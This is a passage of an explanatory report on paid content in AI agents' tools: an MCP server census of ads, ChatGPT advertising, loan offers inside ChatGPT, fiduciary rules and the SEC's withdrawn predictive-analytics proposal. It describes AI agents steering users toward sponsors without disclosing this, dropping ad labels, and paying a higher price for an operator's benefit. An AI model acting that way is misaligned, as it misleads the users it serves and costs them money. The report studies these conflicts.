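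Sorting loans by total cost, as suggested earlier, applies the same idea. Such code needs a precise rule for which product is better, and that rule is easier to write for a fixed-rate loan than for an investment fund.

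## Measurements of paid content in deployed tools and assistants

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the paid content, or the instruction to favour a sponsor, themselves. Pouryousef and colleagues searched for paid content in services that agents can already call. Their census, from November 2026, covers remote MCP servers, which agents reach over the internet, and packages, which people install to run a server on their own computer.

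### How the census found and tested servers

No single directory lists every MCP server, so the researchers looked for traces that operators leave when they set one up. They crawled 41 directories, collected packages with "mcp" in their names from two large software registries, and read configuration files that developers had published on GitHub. They also searched the public logs of website security certificates for addresses containing "mcp". They identified 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents and assistants and took server addresses from those networks' documentation.

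On 12 November the researchers contacted 332,130 addresses, and 101,363 responded with a list of what they offered. A language model wrote suitable queries for the tools on these servers. The researchers called only tools that appeared to read information without changing anything, and skipped any that involved private data or could bill an advertiser for a click. They also searched the code of 122,656 packages without installing or running them.

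A result counted as an ad only if there was evidence of payment, such as a "Sponsored" label, an affiliate identifier in the link, or the operator's statement that it earns commissions. Search terms identified likely cases, which language models then checked against a written definition.

| Result | Servers |
|---|---|
| Responded and listed what they offer | 101,363 |
| Gave a usable result to at least one query | 79,892 |
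| Returned ads | 226 |
| Declared advertising in their descriptions but returned no confirmed ads | 353 |
| Any evidence of ads | 579 |

The 579 servers are 0.57% of those that responded. Among packages, 52 (0.04%) served ads, and another 18 would if the person deploying them supplied an advertising or affiliate identifier.

The figure for servers therefore includes many that never returned a confirmed ad. The 226 that did are 0.28% of the servers that gave a usable result. The researchers also scaled up from a sample labeled by a single smaller model and estimated that 496 servers return ads, or 0.56% of the 87,958 in that calculation. This is more than twice the confirmed number, so either the confirmed count omits many servers that return ads or the smaller model labeled too much content as ads.

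### Servers, calls and users

All of these percentages give every server equal weight, however many people use it. The census did not measure calls or users, so the 579 servers with ads, 0.57% of the total, could handle a tenth of all calls or almost none. Many MCP servers do jobs in which nobody has a product to sell, such as managing code, so an agent looking for a loan or a hotel probably encounters ads more often than the average suggests.

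Pouryousef and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. Another 159,724 addresses required credentials, so the researchers could not see what those servers return. The two largest directories blocked crawlers. The researchers sent queries on only a few dates and from one location, and fewer than half of the tools that met the safety criteria gave a usable result.

For inherited conflicts, the bigger gap is that the census counts only payment that leaves visible evidence. A loan service that sold its top positions, left them unlabelled and used ordinary links would count as free of ads. The census also can't detect a product that a service left out. But it could overcount too, because the researchers never verified that money changed hands, and some operators may send links through their own address only to count clicks.

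### Who adds the ads

To find out who had inserted the ads, the researchers merged those with the same destination, which left 5,163. They studied labels and links in 6,499 ads, a count that apparently includes the repeats.

Operators had inserted 2,807 of the 5,163 ads, or 54%, and were the best-supported source on 116 of the 226 servers. Outside suppliers, such as ad networks, had inserted 4%. The researchers couldn't trace the other 42%, and because an operator's own links are the easiest to trace, the true split may be different. In 49 of the 52 packages the operator had added the ads, and the other three carried sponsored cards from an ad network called Lulu. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different counts, 117 servers and 48 packages.)

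There were many ad networks for agents, but few of these servers used them. Only 10 mentioned one in their descriptions. Of the 173 networks, 107 place ads only in chat apps and agent programs, not in tool results.

Most of the traceable paid content was affiliate links, which operators added on 97 servers, compared with nine for sponsored items. Affiliate links distort results less because an operator can attach one to a result it would have returned anyway, whereas a sponsored item can change which results the agent gets and in what order.

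### How ads change with the query

In a further test, the researchers queried 171 tools that returned ads. They gave each tool two topics, each in two forms. For most tools, one form was just the name of the topic and the other added an intention to buy, as in "buy headphones online". The researchers repeated the set five times, 15 minutes apart.

The similarity score for two responses was the number of ads that appeared in both divided by the number that appeared in either. Two responses with five ads each, four of them shared, would score 4/6, or 0.67. Repeating a query gave almost the same ads, with an average score of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the score by 0.42, and changing only the intention lowered it by 0.40.

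The averages combine tools that behaved very differently. Changing the topic made no difference to the ads in 45% of tools, while 29% replaced almost all of their ads.

Differences in ads between queries don't show that sellers pay to appear for particular queries. If a shopping service adds its affiliate identifier to every link, searches for shoes and headphones will return different "ads" simply because they return different products. But an operator who tests a service with a single query may miss its ads, especially since 11.4% of the responses from these tools contained none. One response that contains an ad is usually enough to check the labelling, because each tool labelled its ads, or failed to, in the same way for every query.

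### What the labels and links reveal

Pouryousef and colleagues checked the 6,499 ads for five pieces of information drawn from two sets of rules. FTC guidance calls for a clear and conspicuous disclosure of advertising. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires that people be able to tell that an item is advertising, who is behind it and why it was shown to them.

| Information | Share of ads |
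|---|---|
| Advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| Commercial relationship, such as a commission | 28.7% |
| Explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |

No ad had all five, and 42.2% had none. Ads in structured data fields had three on average, and ads marked in running text had 1.2. Part of that gap is automatic, because a dedicated ad field both labels an item and separates it from the rest. The researchers did not establish which rules applied to each server, so the missing information doesn't prove that operators broke the law.

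Only 35.1% of the links showed where they led. Another 41.0% went through a redirect on the operator's own address, and 23.9% went through an affiliate network that concealed the destination. An agent has to open either kind of indirect link to learn what it is recommending, and opening it may register as a click and earn someone money. The agent also lacks web browsers' defences against tracking through redirects.

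Ad blockers would not help much. EasyList, a widely used blocklist for web advertising, matched only 4.5% of the links. Many of the others start at the operator's or shop's ordinary address, which a blocker can't block without also blocking unpaid content.

### Why the rules fail when a model reads the label

A model that reads a labelled ad in a tool's output may drop the label, reword it or move it away from the product in its answer. The user could then see an unlabelled recommendation even if the service followed the rules exactly.

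Responsibility for the lost label is hard to assign. The service labelled the ad in the only place it could, and the advertiser didn't pay the agent's operator. Rules written for whoever shows an ad to the public don't obviously require either company to make sure the label reaches the user.

The census ends with the server's response, so it doesn't show how often agents pass labels on. In the flight-booking tests, models often didn't disclose a sponsor, but their operator had told them to favour it. A neutral agent might disclose sponsors more often. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest finding out by feeding the responses they collected to real agents.

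### A label the model cannot drop

To remedy this, they propose a standard annotation for each ad in an MCP result. It would contain a flag marking the item as sponsored, the advertiser's name, the reason the ad was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. For loan B in the earlier example, the annotation might state that the lender pays for first place and pays a commission on each loan. The application that runs the agent could show the annotation next to the item, regardless of what the model wrote.

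The researchers want the annotation in the protocol because operators insert so many of the ads themselves. A standard that only ad networks adopted would cover few of these servers.

The display would work best when the agent shows its user a list of products. If the agent reads ten loan offers and recommends one in its own words, the application has to work out which annotation applies to that recommendation. If the agent completes a purchase unattended, nobody may read the annotation in time. The proposal also has no field for the payment amount, which an agent would need to subtract the effect of a commission from a score.

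Operators have little reason to fill in the annotation truthfully, since models tend to avoid products labelled as sponsored. They could have even less reason on ChatGPT, where OpenAI's guidelines forbid plugins from serving advertisements, because an operator that annotated an item as sponsored would be admitting to a breach. The annotation would work there only if OpenAI tolerated labelled ads and penalised unlabelled ones.

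Pouryousef and colleagues propose audits in which applications and directories compare an operator's declarations with the links in the same result. An affiliate identifier in a link, or a redirect through the operator's address, suggests a commission. About 42% of the ad links contained a visible affiliate parameter, so a program could make many of these checks automatically.

After a failed check, a directory could remove operators that make false declarations, and an application could mark every undeclared redirect as a probable ad. A false declaration would also give a regulator a specific misstatement to pursue, as the FTC had with LendEDU's claims about its rankings. But checking links would not expose a lender that pays a monthly invoice for a better position. Someone would need to see the service's contracts or accounts to find that payment.

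### Where ChatGPT puts its ads

If a model never reads an ad, the ad can't influence its answer in this way. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's advertising along these lines. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa studied the ads in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026. They set up 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers and generally promoted a company, not a particular product.

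Accounts associated with lower median household incomes were more likely to see ads. Each additional $1,000 of income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so a $20,000 difference would lower them by about a third. The study can't explain the pattern, and it doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people. In the flight-booking tests, by contrast, models recommended the sponsor more often to richer customers.

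Marketing companies have measured how often ads appear. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses reviewed using the marketing platform Evertune. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports ads on 26% of 50,006 commercial queries, all below the answer. Lurie and colleagues found about three ads per hundred conversations. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference, and none of these rates measures how often an average user sees ads.

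OpenAI's current policy, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape or rank its answers. The model can't see the ads by default, but a user can share one with it and ask about it. Ads normally appear below the answer, and OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

Conversations do affect which ads ChatGPT shows, since a language model reads the conversation and nominates ads that might suit it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics. Its policy lists health, mental health and politics among these but not personal finance, and lenders and other financial companies may advertise if they meet its criteria. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported four changes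 to these rules between March and August.

The audits support OpenAI's account of where the ads appear, but they provide much less evidence about whether advertising affects the answers. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the answer cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of placements in SE Ranking's data. That is mildly reassuring, but about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the question, and an answer would rarely cite those advertisers anyway. A proper test would compare answers to the same questions before, during and after a company's advertising campaign.

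Google may show ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). An agent that uses such a summary as a source might find it harder to tell the ad from the answer.

By October 2026, OpenAI had extended ads to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In September it also began testing a new format, Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The user chooses to click the ad, but the advice then comes from a sponsored AI, much like the advisers in the flight-booking tests.

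### Loan offers inside ChatGPT

BestMoney, a financial comparison site, accounted for 13.56% of the ads in SE Ranking's data. Its ads appear outside ChatGPT's answers, but a comparison service that connects to ChatGPT as an app can supply material for the answer itself.

Credit Karma, which belongs to the software company Intuit, shows people their credit scores and recommends credit cards and loans. Intuit says users in the United States can now use its app in ChatGPT to shop for cards and loans that fit their needs and that they are more likely to be approved for. If they connect their accounts, the offers draw on their financial profile.

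Credit Karma states on its website that the bank or lender typically pays the company when a member gets a product through one of its recommendations. In its notice in Apple's App Store, Credit Karma describes the personal-loan offers as coming from "third party advertisers" that pay it.

Intuit's launch announcement for the ChatGPT app doesn't mention such payments. It also doesn't state whether they affect which offers appear or in what order, whether users see a notice about them inside ChatGPT, or whether OpenAI receives a share. *Intuit Strikes $100M Deal to Bring TurboTax and QuickBooks Into ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reports that the wider deal between the two companies is worth $100 million, but that figure doesn't show whether OpenAI receives a share of the payments. If OpenAI earned money on each loan, the conflict would be partly its own; otherwise, ChatGPT would inherit it from Credit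 Karma.

None of this shows that the offers are bad. Because payment usually depends on approval, Credit Karma has a reason to recommend products that members can get, but no similar reason to prefer the cheapest loan or one from a lender that pays nothing.

The incentive to recommend offers users are likely to get has also failed before. The FTC alleged that between 2018 and 2021 Credit Karma sent users deceptive "pre-approved" offers, knowing that people were more likely to respond if they expected approval. For many of these offers, the companies making the offers rejected nearly a third of applicants, and the credit checks could lower applicants' scores. An agent that read "pre-approved" in a tool's output would have had little reason to doubt it.

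SecureLend is more open about giving some lenders priority, which it mentions in the documentation for its loan-comparison service. An operator who reads this knows to re-sort the results, but a borrower who sees only the agent's answer may never learn about the priority.

The census would probably have missed the personalised offers in Credit Karma's app, because they depend on the user's Intuit login. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans have no ads, but Intuit's apps are available on both, so a paying subscriber can still get loan offers from lenders that pay Credit Karma.

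## Fiduciary and best-interest standards: what they require and what they changed

When a fund company pays a screening tool to favour its products, US law protects the eventual buyer mainly through the duties of whoever recommends the fund. An investment adviser owes the buyer a fiduciary duty, and a broker owes a best-interest duty. The company that provides a general AI assistant may owe neither. Both duties mainly address the adviser's or broker's own conflicts, so they are an imperfect fit for conflicts inherited from a tool.

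### The investment adviser's duty

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 doesn't define a fiduciary duty. The duty comes from the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Act's ban on defrauding clients, in a case against Capital Gains Research Bureau, which sent a monthly newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, the firm bought a stock, recommended it as a long-term investment, and sold its own holding at a profit once the price rose, without telling subscribers about these trades.

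In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the US Supreme Court reversed two lower courts that had refused to order disclosure because the SEC had not shown that the company meant to harm its clients or had cost them money. The Court held that the SEC had to prove neither, even if the company sincerely believed its advice. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to eliminate "or at least to expose" conflicts that might bias an adviser, consciously or unconsciously. By that reasoning, advisers like the Canadian ones who bought the same poor funds for themselves would still have to disclose their commissions.

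The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) explains what the duties of care and loyalty require. Under the duty of care, an adviser must understand the client's finances and goals. It must also investigate an investment well enough "not to base its advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information". A paid list can mislead by leaving a product out, which makes its information incomplete. The adviser may choose a more expensive product only if it has reasons that outweigh the extra cost.

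Under the duty of loyalty, the adviser must eliminate a conflict or disclose it clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. Telling clients that a conflict "may" exist isn't enough when it already does. Consent can be implicit, as when a client receives the disclosure and stays with the adviser. But the adviser can't rely on consent if it should know that the client didn't understand. If a conflict is too complicated to explain, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it enough that it can be explained.

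Implicit consent is a weak safeguard, given how little disclosure achieved in the experiments with human advisers. The SEC adds a stronger safeguard by requiring that the advice still serve the client's best interest after the client consents. The client also cannot waive the fiduciary duty as a whole. An adviser can violate part of the Act through simple negligence, so it may be liable for relying on a tool it did not know was biased.

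### The broker's duty

Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, applies when a broker recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account to someone investing for personal purposes. The current text, in the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, contains four obligations:

- **Disclosure.** The broker must tell the customer in writing, no later than the recommendation, about fees, material limits on what it may recommend, and conflicts associated with the recommendation.
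- **Care.** The broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest.
- **Conflict of interest.** The firm must have policies to disclose or eliminate conflicts and to reduce incentives for its staff to put themselves or the firm first. It must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to particular securities over a limited period.
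- **Compliance.** The firm must have and enforce written policies for following the regulation.

The table compares the two standards.

| | Investment adviser | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Scope in time | The whole relationship | The moment of each recommendation |
| Commissions | Allowed with disclosure and informed consent | Allowed with disclosure, subject to limits on staff incentives |
| Form of disclosure | Need not be in writing, but must allow informed consent | In writing, with no separate consent requirement |
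| Monitoring | As the client's interest requires, within the agreed service | None unless the broker agrees to it |
| Outside tools | No specific rule, but a duty to investigate reasonably | No specific rule, but a duty of diligence, care and skill |

The SEC staff bulletin *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations* concludes that the two standards generally give brokers and advisers similar responsibilities to ordinary investors. The standards differ most after the purchase. An adviser managing a portfolio has to keep reviewing a fund that a paid tool suggested, while a broker usually doesn't. But if a broker has agreed to monitor the account, the best-interest standard covers even an implicit recommendation to keep the fund, according to *Regulation Best Interest* by the securities industry group SIFMA.

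Under the same bulletin, a financial professional can't rely solely on the firm's approved list of investments and must personally understand each recommendation. Picking the best option from a short menu isn't enough either, because every option may be unsuitable for the client. This guidance concerns a firm's own list, but it applies at least as strongly to a list on which an outside company has sold places.

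Staff bulletins have no legal force, but this one cites settled enforcement cases that support it. In 2021 and 2022 the SEC found that three advisers had breached their duty of care by choosing money market funds that generated revenue sharing and not considering better or cheaper ones. An adviser who accepts a paid screener's first result could make the same mistake without receiving any of the revenue.

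A companion bulletin, the SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest* (2022), states that disclosure alone satisfies neither standard. A firm that can't reduce a conflict enough may have to eliminate it or decline to give the advice. The bulletin's examples of conflicts include benefits other than money and third-party payments unrelated to sales.

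### Retirement accounts

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) may also apply to US retirement savings. It holds fiduciaries to high standards of prudence and loyalty and exposes them to lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks*. The dispute has been over who counts as a fiduciary.

The Labor Department's five-part test for fiduciary status dates from 1975. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*, a person must give investment advice, do so regularly, and have a mutual agreement that the advice will be the primary basis for decisions and will reflect the plan's needs. A single suggestion to roll over a workplace pension into a personal account may fail the regularity requirement, even if it concerns someone's entire savings.

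The department has twice tried to widen the definition. A federal appeals court struck down its 2016 rule in 2018. Its 2024 rule would have covered rollovers, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck it down on an unopposed motion in March 2026, in *Federation of Americans for Consumer Choice v. United States Department of Labor* (2026). A second Texas court did the same that month, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test*.

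The US Department of Labor then restored the 1975 test, effective 20 April 2026, and had no plans at the time to write another rule, according to IFEBP's *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026). Someone who asks an AI assistant about a rollover once therefore probably doesn't make its operator a fiduciary under ERISA. A person who consults it every month could show regularity more easily, but would still need to show the mutual agreement.

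### Stricter rules in Europe

The EU and the UK restrict the payments themselves. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, portfolio managers and advisers who describe themselves as independent can't keep commissions from product providers. Other advisers can keep a commission if they disclose it, it improves the service to the client, and it doesn't stop them from acting in the client's best interest. Member states can set stricter rules, and the Netherlands has its own ban.

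After backing away from a complete ban, the European Commission proposed in May 2023 to extend the existing ban only to sales made without advice. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement that left out this extension and tightened the conditions on commissions instead.

The UK went further. Since the end of 2012, advisers who make personal recommendations of retail investments have had to charge clients directly and can't take commission from providers. The rule doesn't cover mortgages. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, has since designed a cheaper service called targeted support to help people who don't pay for advice. In this service, due to start in April 2026, firms make suggestions to groups of customers with similar circumstances.

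Banning commissions to advisers removes the adviser's own conflict, but it doesn't by itself stop fund companies from paying for placement in a tool that advisers use. An adviser who charges only fees can still inherit the tool's conflict.

### What the duties changed

Two studies of annuities provide some of the best evidence on fiduciary duties in the United States. One of them, *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* by Egan, Ge and Tang, examined variable annuities, which combine investment funds with insurance. Insurers typically paid brokers more to sell worse annuities, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the Labor Department proposed the fiduciary rule that courts later struck down, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Sales also became more sensitive to expenses, and insurers offered relatively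 more low-cost products.

The rule never took full effect, so firms were largely responding to the prospect of a duty. Their response shows that they could change what they sold fairly quickly, but not whether the improvement would have lasted.

In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared annuity sales on either side of borders between states whose courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty and states whose courts don't. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 on $100,000. Compliance costs could have produced some of this increase by driving out certain brokers, but the researchers concluded that the duty also restrained bad advice directly.

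Annuities are complicated and often pay high commissions, so a duty may achieve less for simple, cheap products. In both studies, the broker who owed the duty also had the financial interest in the sale, so neither shows how well a duty works when the bias comes from a tool whose payments the adviser never sees.

In the UK, a 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the FCA found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions, which suggests that commissions had been influencing advice. But the number of advisers fell from roughly 40,000 at the end of 2011 to 31,000 a year later, and several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers. The same reforms required advisers to have better qualifications, so the ban on commissions may not have caused the whole decline.

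In 2016, a review by the Treasury and the FCA concluded that firms still needed cheaper ways to advise people with modest savings. In the FCA's surveys, the share of adults who had recently taken regulated advice rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020, so access was low but did not keep falling. As in the Oregon retirement plan, whether people were worse off without a commission-paid adviser probably depended on the alternatives they had.

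### Three agents that call the same fund screener

Suppose fund companies pay for higher positions in a screening tool's results. The tool ranks a fund that charges 0.60% a year above a nearly identical fund that charges 0.10%. An investor who puts $50,000 into the more expensive fund pays $250 more a year. Three agents call the tool and recommend the more expensive fund.

The first agent belongs to a registered investment adviser, which owes its client a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty whether an employee or a program produces the advice. The SEC enforced this duty against the robo-advisers of Schwab and Wahed. If the adviser pays full price for the screener and gets nothing from the fund companies, its problem falls under the duty of care, as it does for a firm that rents a biased white-label platform. The adviser could meet that duty by comparing the screener's result with similar funds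 from a source that takes no money from fund companies.

If the adviser gets the screener free because fund companies pay for it, that benefit could be a conflict that the adviser must eliminate or disclose, since it might influence the choice of screener. The Investment Adviser Association's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Economic Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that SEC examiners have found deficiencies where financial incentives may influence advisers' choice of service providers.

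The screener owes its obligations mainly to the adviser, under their contract. It might itself count as an investment adviser, because the Act covers people paid to advise others on securities "through publication or writings". But the SEC's 2019 interpretation leaves open how far the Act applies to impersonal advice, which doesn't claim to meet a particular person's needs. The client's clearest claim is therefore against the adviser.

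The second agent belongs to a broker, which owes a retail customer the four obligations of Regulation Best Interest when the agent recommends the fund. The broker must have a reasonable basis for the recommendation, and it would struggle to explain why a nearly identical fund with a fee six times as high serves the customer. If the agent can recommend only funds that pay the screener, the broker probably has to disclose that limitation too. The regulation is therefore more explicit than the adviser's duty about products missing from a list.

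The rules on incentives fit AI agents less well. Firms must reduce conflicts that tempt "a natural person" on their staff, and an AI agent isn't one. Firms must still disclose or eliminate their own conflicts, but the regulation doesn't require a broker to remove a quota that a fund company has agreed with the screener. In 2023 the SEC proposed regulating conflicts in such technology directly, but it later withdrew the proposal. Once the customer has bought the fund, the broker generally has no duty to revisit the recommendation.

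The third agent is a general assistant whose maker isn't registered as an adviser or a broker. The SEC's interpretation could still apply, since it also covers advisers who are exempt from registering. The test is whether the maker is in the business of giving investment advice for compensation. A subscription might be compensation, but the maker could argue that it sells a general-purpose tool. It could also point to *Lowe v. SEC*, the 1985 Supreme Court decision that excluded publishers of genuine, impersonal newsletters. That argument is weaker when the assistant asks about a user's age, savings and goals and then names a fund.

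Unless a court or regulator decides otherwise, the user of such an assistant can probably rely only on general consumer law, such as the ban on deceptive practices. An honest assistant that repeats a biased ranking may not have deceived anyone. Erickson (2026) likewise concludes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty.

The assistant could instead call a tool run by a registered broker. The broker would owe a duty to any retail customer who received its recommendation, but the regulation defines that customer as a person or the person's "legal representative". It is unclear whether an AI agent asking on someone's behalf fits that definition. The broker must also give the customer its disclosure in writing, but an agent could fail to pass that on, as it could with an advertising label.

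### Loans

None of these investment rules protects the borrower with the $25,000 debt. The nearest equivalent was the CFPB's 2024 circular on steering by comparison sites, which the bureau has withdrawn. The underlying statute still bars companies from taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on them to act in the consumer's interests. State attorneys general can also enforce the statute, but they can no longer cite the circular as the bureau's current view.

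The statute fits a borrower who visits a comparison site better than one who asks an agent. When the agent consults the site, the site profits from steering, but the borrower may not know the site exists and so can hardly rely on it. The borrower does rely on the agent, but the agent's operator gains nothing from the steering and so takes no obvious advantage. A court could treat reliance on the agent as reliance on the services behind it, but the statute's wording doesn't clearly require that.

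### Giving AI agents a duty of loyalty

Some researchers would extend a duty of loyalty to AI agents in general. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) starts from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent shouldn't do, so the law requires the agent to act for the benefit of the person it represents.

Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and chooses the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai point out that companies can cause this through hidden instructions that take priority over the user's. They want developers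 to train agents to be loyal to the user within the law.

They also argue that companies could benefit from acting before regulators force them to. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system against counterfeit goods that no law specifically required, and the system helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. A record of protecting users from disloyal agents might similarly help an AI company in court, although no court has yet had to decide that.

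Erickson argues that a company that designs its assistant to seem like an attentive, knowledgeable adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. The assistant would act in the user's best interest, protect private information, and, when it has a conflict of interest, disclose it or decline to answer. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when a user asked about small-business loans. Erickson suggests requiring disclosure whenever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised.

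In both examples, the operator has the conflict. If the deal in the first example were between the seller and an outside shopping service, the agent could be entirely loyal and still pay $450. Loyalty would help only if it included a duty of care, such as a duty to find out who pays a service and to check its results. Training has the same limitation if it treats services the user has authorised as trustworthy, as Huang and colleagues' method does.

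One objection is that an AI agent isn't a legal person. It can't pay damages, and punishment doesn't deter it. Riedl and Desai accept this and warn against equating software with human agents. Erickson answers that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent, which is how the law already treats robo-advisers. This works well when one company is responsible, but when different companies make the model, run the agent and supply the loan service, a law would have to specify which of them must check the service.

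Users also have different interests. The same assistant may serve two people who want the last cheap seat on a flight, or both the buyer and the seller of a car. Financial advisers face a similar problem when several clients want the same investment. The SEC doesn't require them to divide it equally, but they must disclose how they allocate it and still act in each client's best interest. A user's wishes may also conflict with their welfare. Erickson would have an assistant warn someone who asks about vaping but still provide the information. Such cases are hard, but they are a weak objection to controlling inherited conflicts, since few borrowers would want their loan options ranked by commission.

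The two proposals also differ on privacy. Riedl and Desai want agents to tell sellers whom they represent, so that sellers can judge whether the buyer will pay. Erickson wants agents to keep users' information confidential. An agent could satisfy both by withholding personal details while it compares products and identifying its user only when it makes the purchase.

The last objection is cost. Erickson replies that doctors and lawyers meet fiduciary duties and that AI companies have plenty of money. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because many people can't afford professional advice, and the UK's reforms show that stricter standards can coincide with a loss of advisers. But an AI operator can check a loan service once and use the result for all its users, so the cost per user could be small for a large company. It would be much higher for a small developer, and nobody could thoroughly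 investigate all of the more than 100,000 MCP servers that responded to the November census. A workable duty might therefore cover only services that recommend products or providers, with the most thorough checks for those that recommend loans and investments.

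## The SEC's predictive-analytics proposal and its withdrawal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and investment advisers use with their customers. Firms would have had to test whether this software put their own interests ahead of customers' interests, and change it if it did. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The text still shows how a regulator might write such a duty, and why a duty aimed at a firm's own conflicts can miss one that the firm inherits from a vendor.

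The proposal grew out of concern about trading apps. It addressed one of four areas where SEC staff had recommended action in a 2021 report on trading in GameStop shares, according to the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. In August 2021, the SEC had also asked the public about game-like features, prompts and other designs that encourage people to trade, and received more than 2,300 comments. The rule therefore had to cover an app that nudges customers without advising them, as well as an AI model that recommends a fund.

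### What the rule would have covered

Three definitions in the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) set the scope.

*Covered technology* meant any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The SEC's examples included large language models and a spreadsheet that uses past market correlations to recommend a mix of assets. The SEC excluded web pages that only show an account balance and chatbots that only reset passwords. It also excluded a model that predicts whether a customer would qualify for a credit card, because a credit card isn't an investment. For the same reason, the rule would not have covered an agent looking for a loan.

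*Investor interaction* meant engaging or communicating with an investor, including by trading in an account that the firm manages. The definition applied whether the software dealt with the investor directly or an employee passed on its output by email. It also covered research pages, news alerts and prompts that regulators generally don't treat as recommendations. It excluded purely clerical interactions and those the firm undertook only to meet a legal obligation.

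Under the proposal, a *conflict of interest* existed whenever the technology took into account an interest of the firm, or of an individual associated with it, however little weight that interest had. The SEC acknowledged that economists usually define the term more narrowly, as when one party can gain by harming the other. It chose the wider definition because a firm often can't tell without testing whether one self-serving factor among thousands changes a program's output.

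### What a firm would have had to do

1. **Evaluate.** The firm examines each use of the technology, including uses it can reasonably foresee, to identify conflicts. It tests the technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically after that.
2. **Determine.** The firm decides whether each conflict puts its own interest, or an employee's, ahead of investors' interests.
3. **Eliminate or neutralise.** If so, the firm promptly removes the conflict or stops it from affecting the outcome. This applies even to conflicts that the firm missed but reasonably should have found. The only exception is for conflicts that exist solely because the firm wants people to open an account.
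4. **Document.** The firm adopts written procedures and reviews them every year. It keeps a list of its covered technologies, the results of its tests, the reasons for its decisions, and a record of each time someone altered, overrode or disabled a technology.

Suppose the invented loans from earlier were funds, and a broker's own software scored each one by its value to the customer plus 0.4 times the commission. The score includes the broker's revenue, so there is a conflict. The broker can check whether it matters with an A/B test, comparing the rankings with and without commissions. With them, fund B leads fund A by 104 to 102. Without them, A leads by 100 to 92, so the broker has to act.

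Deleting the commissions from the formula would eliminate the conflict. The broker could instead neutralise it with what the SEC called a counterweight. Doubling the weight on value to the customer, for example, would give A 202 points and B 196. But if B's commission then rose from 30 to 50, B would score 204 and lead again. Because a counterweight can stop working without any change to the program, a firm that has the choice has good reason to prefer elimination.

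An A/B test on the listed funds would not restore fund C, which the broker left out because it pays the broker nothing. However, the SEC treated omission as a way of putting the firm's interests first. In one of its examples, an adviser's model rejects investments with acceptable returns for clients because the adviser's performance fee would be too small. Under the proposal, the adviser would have had to correct that.

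The second step left firms considerable room for judgement. In another example, a firm's software tells customers to "hold steady" when markets are volatile, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. The SEC thought the firm could reasonably conclude that this didn't put its interest first if the main purpose was to stop customers from overreacting. A firm like Schwab, which defended its large cash holdings as protection in volatile periods, might have reached a similar conclusion about its product.

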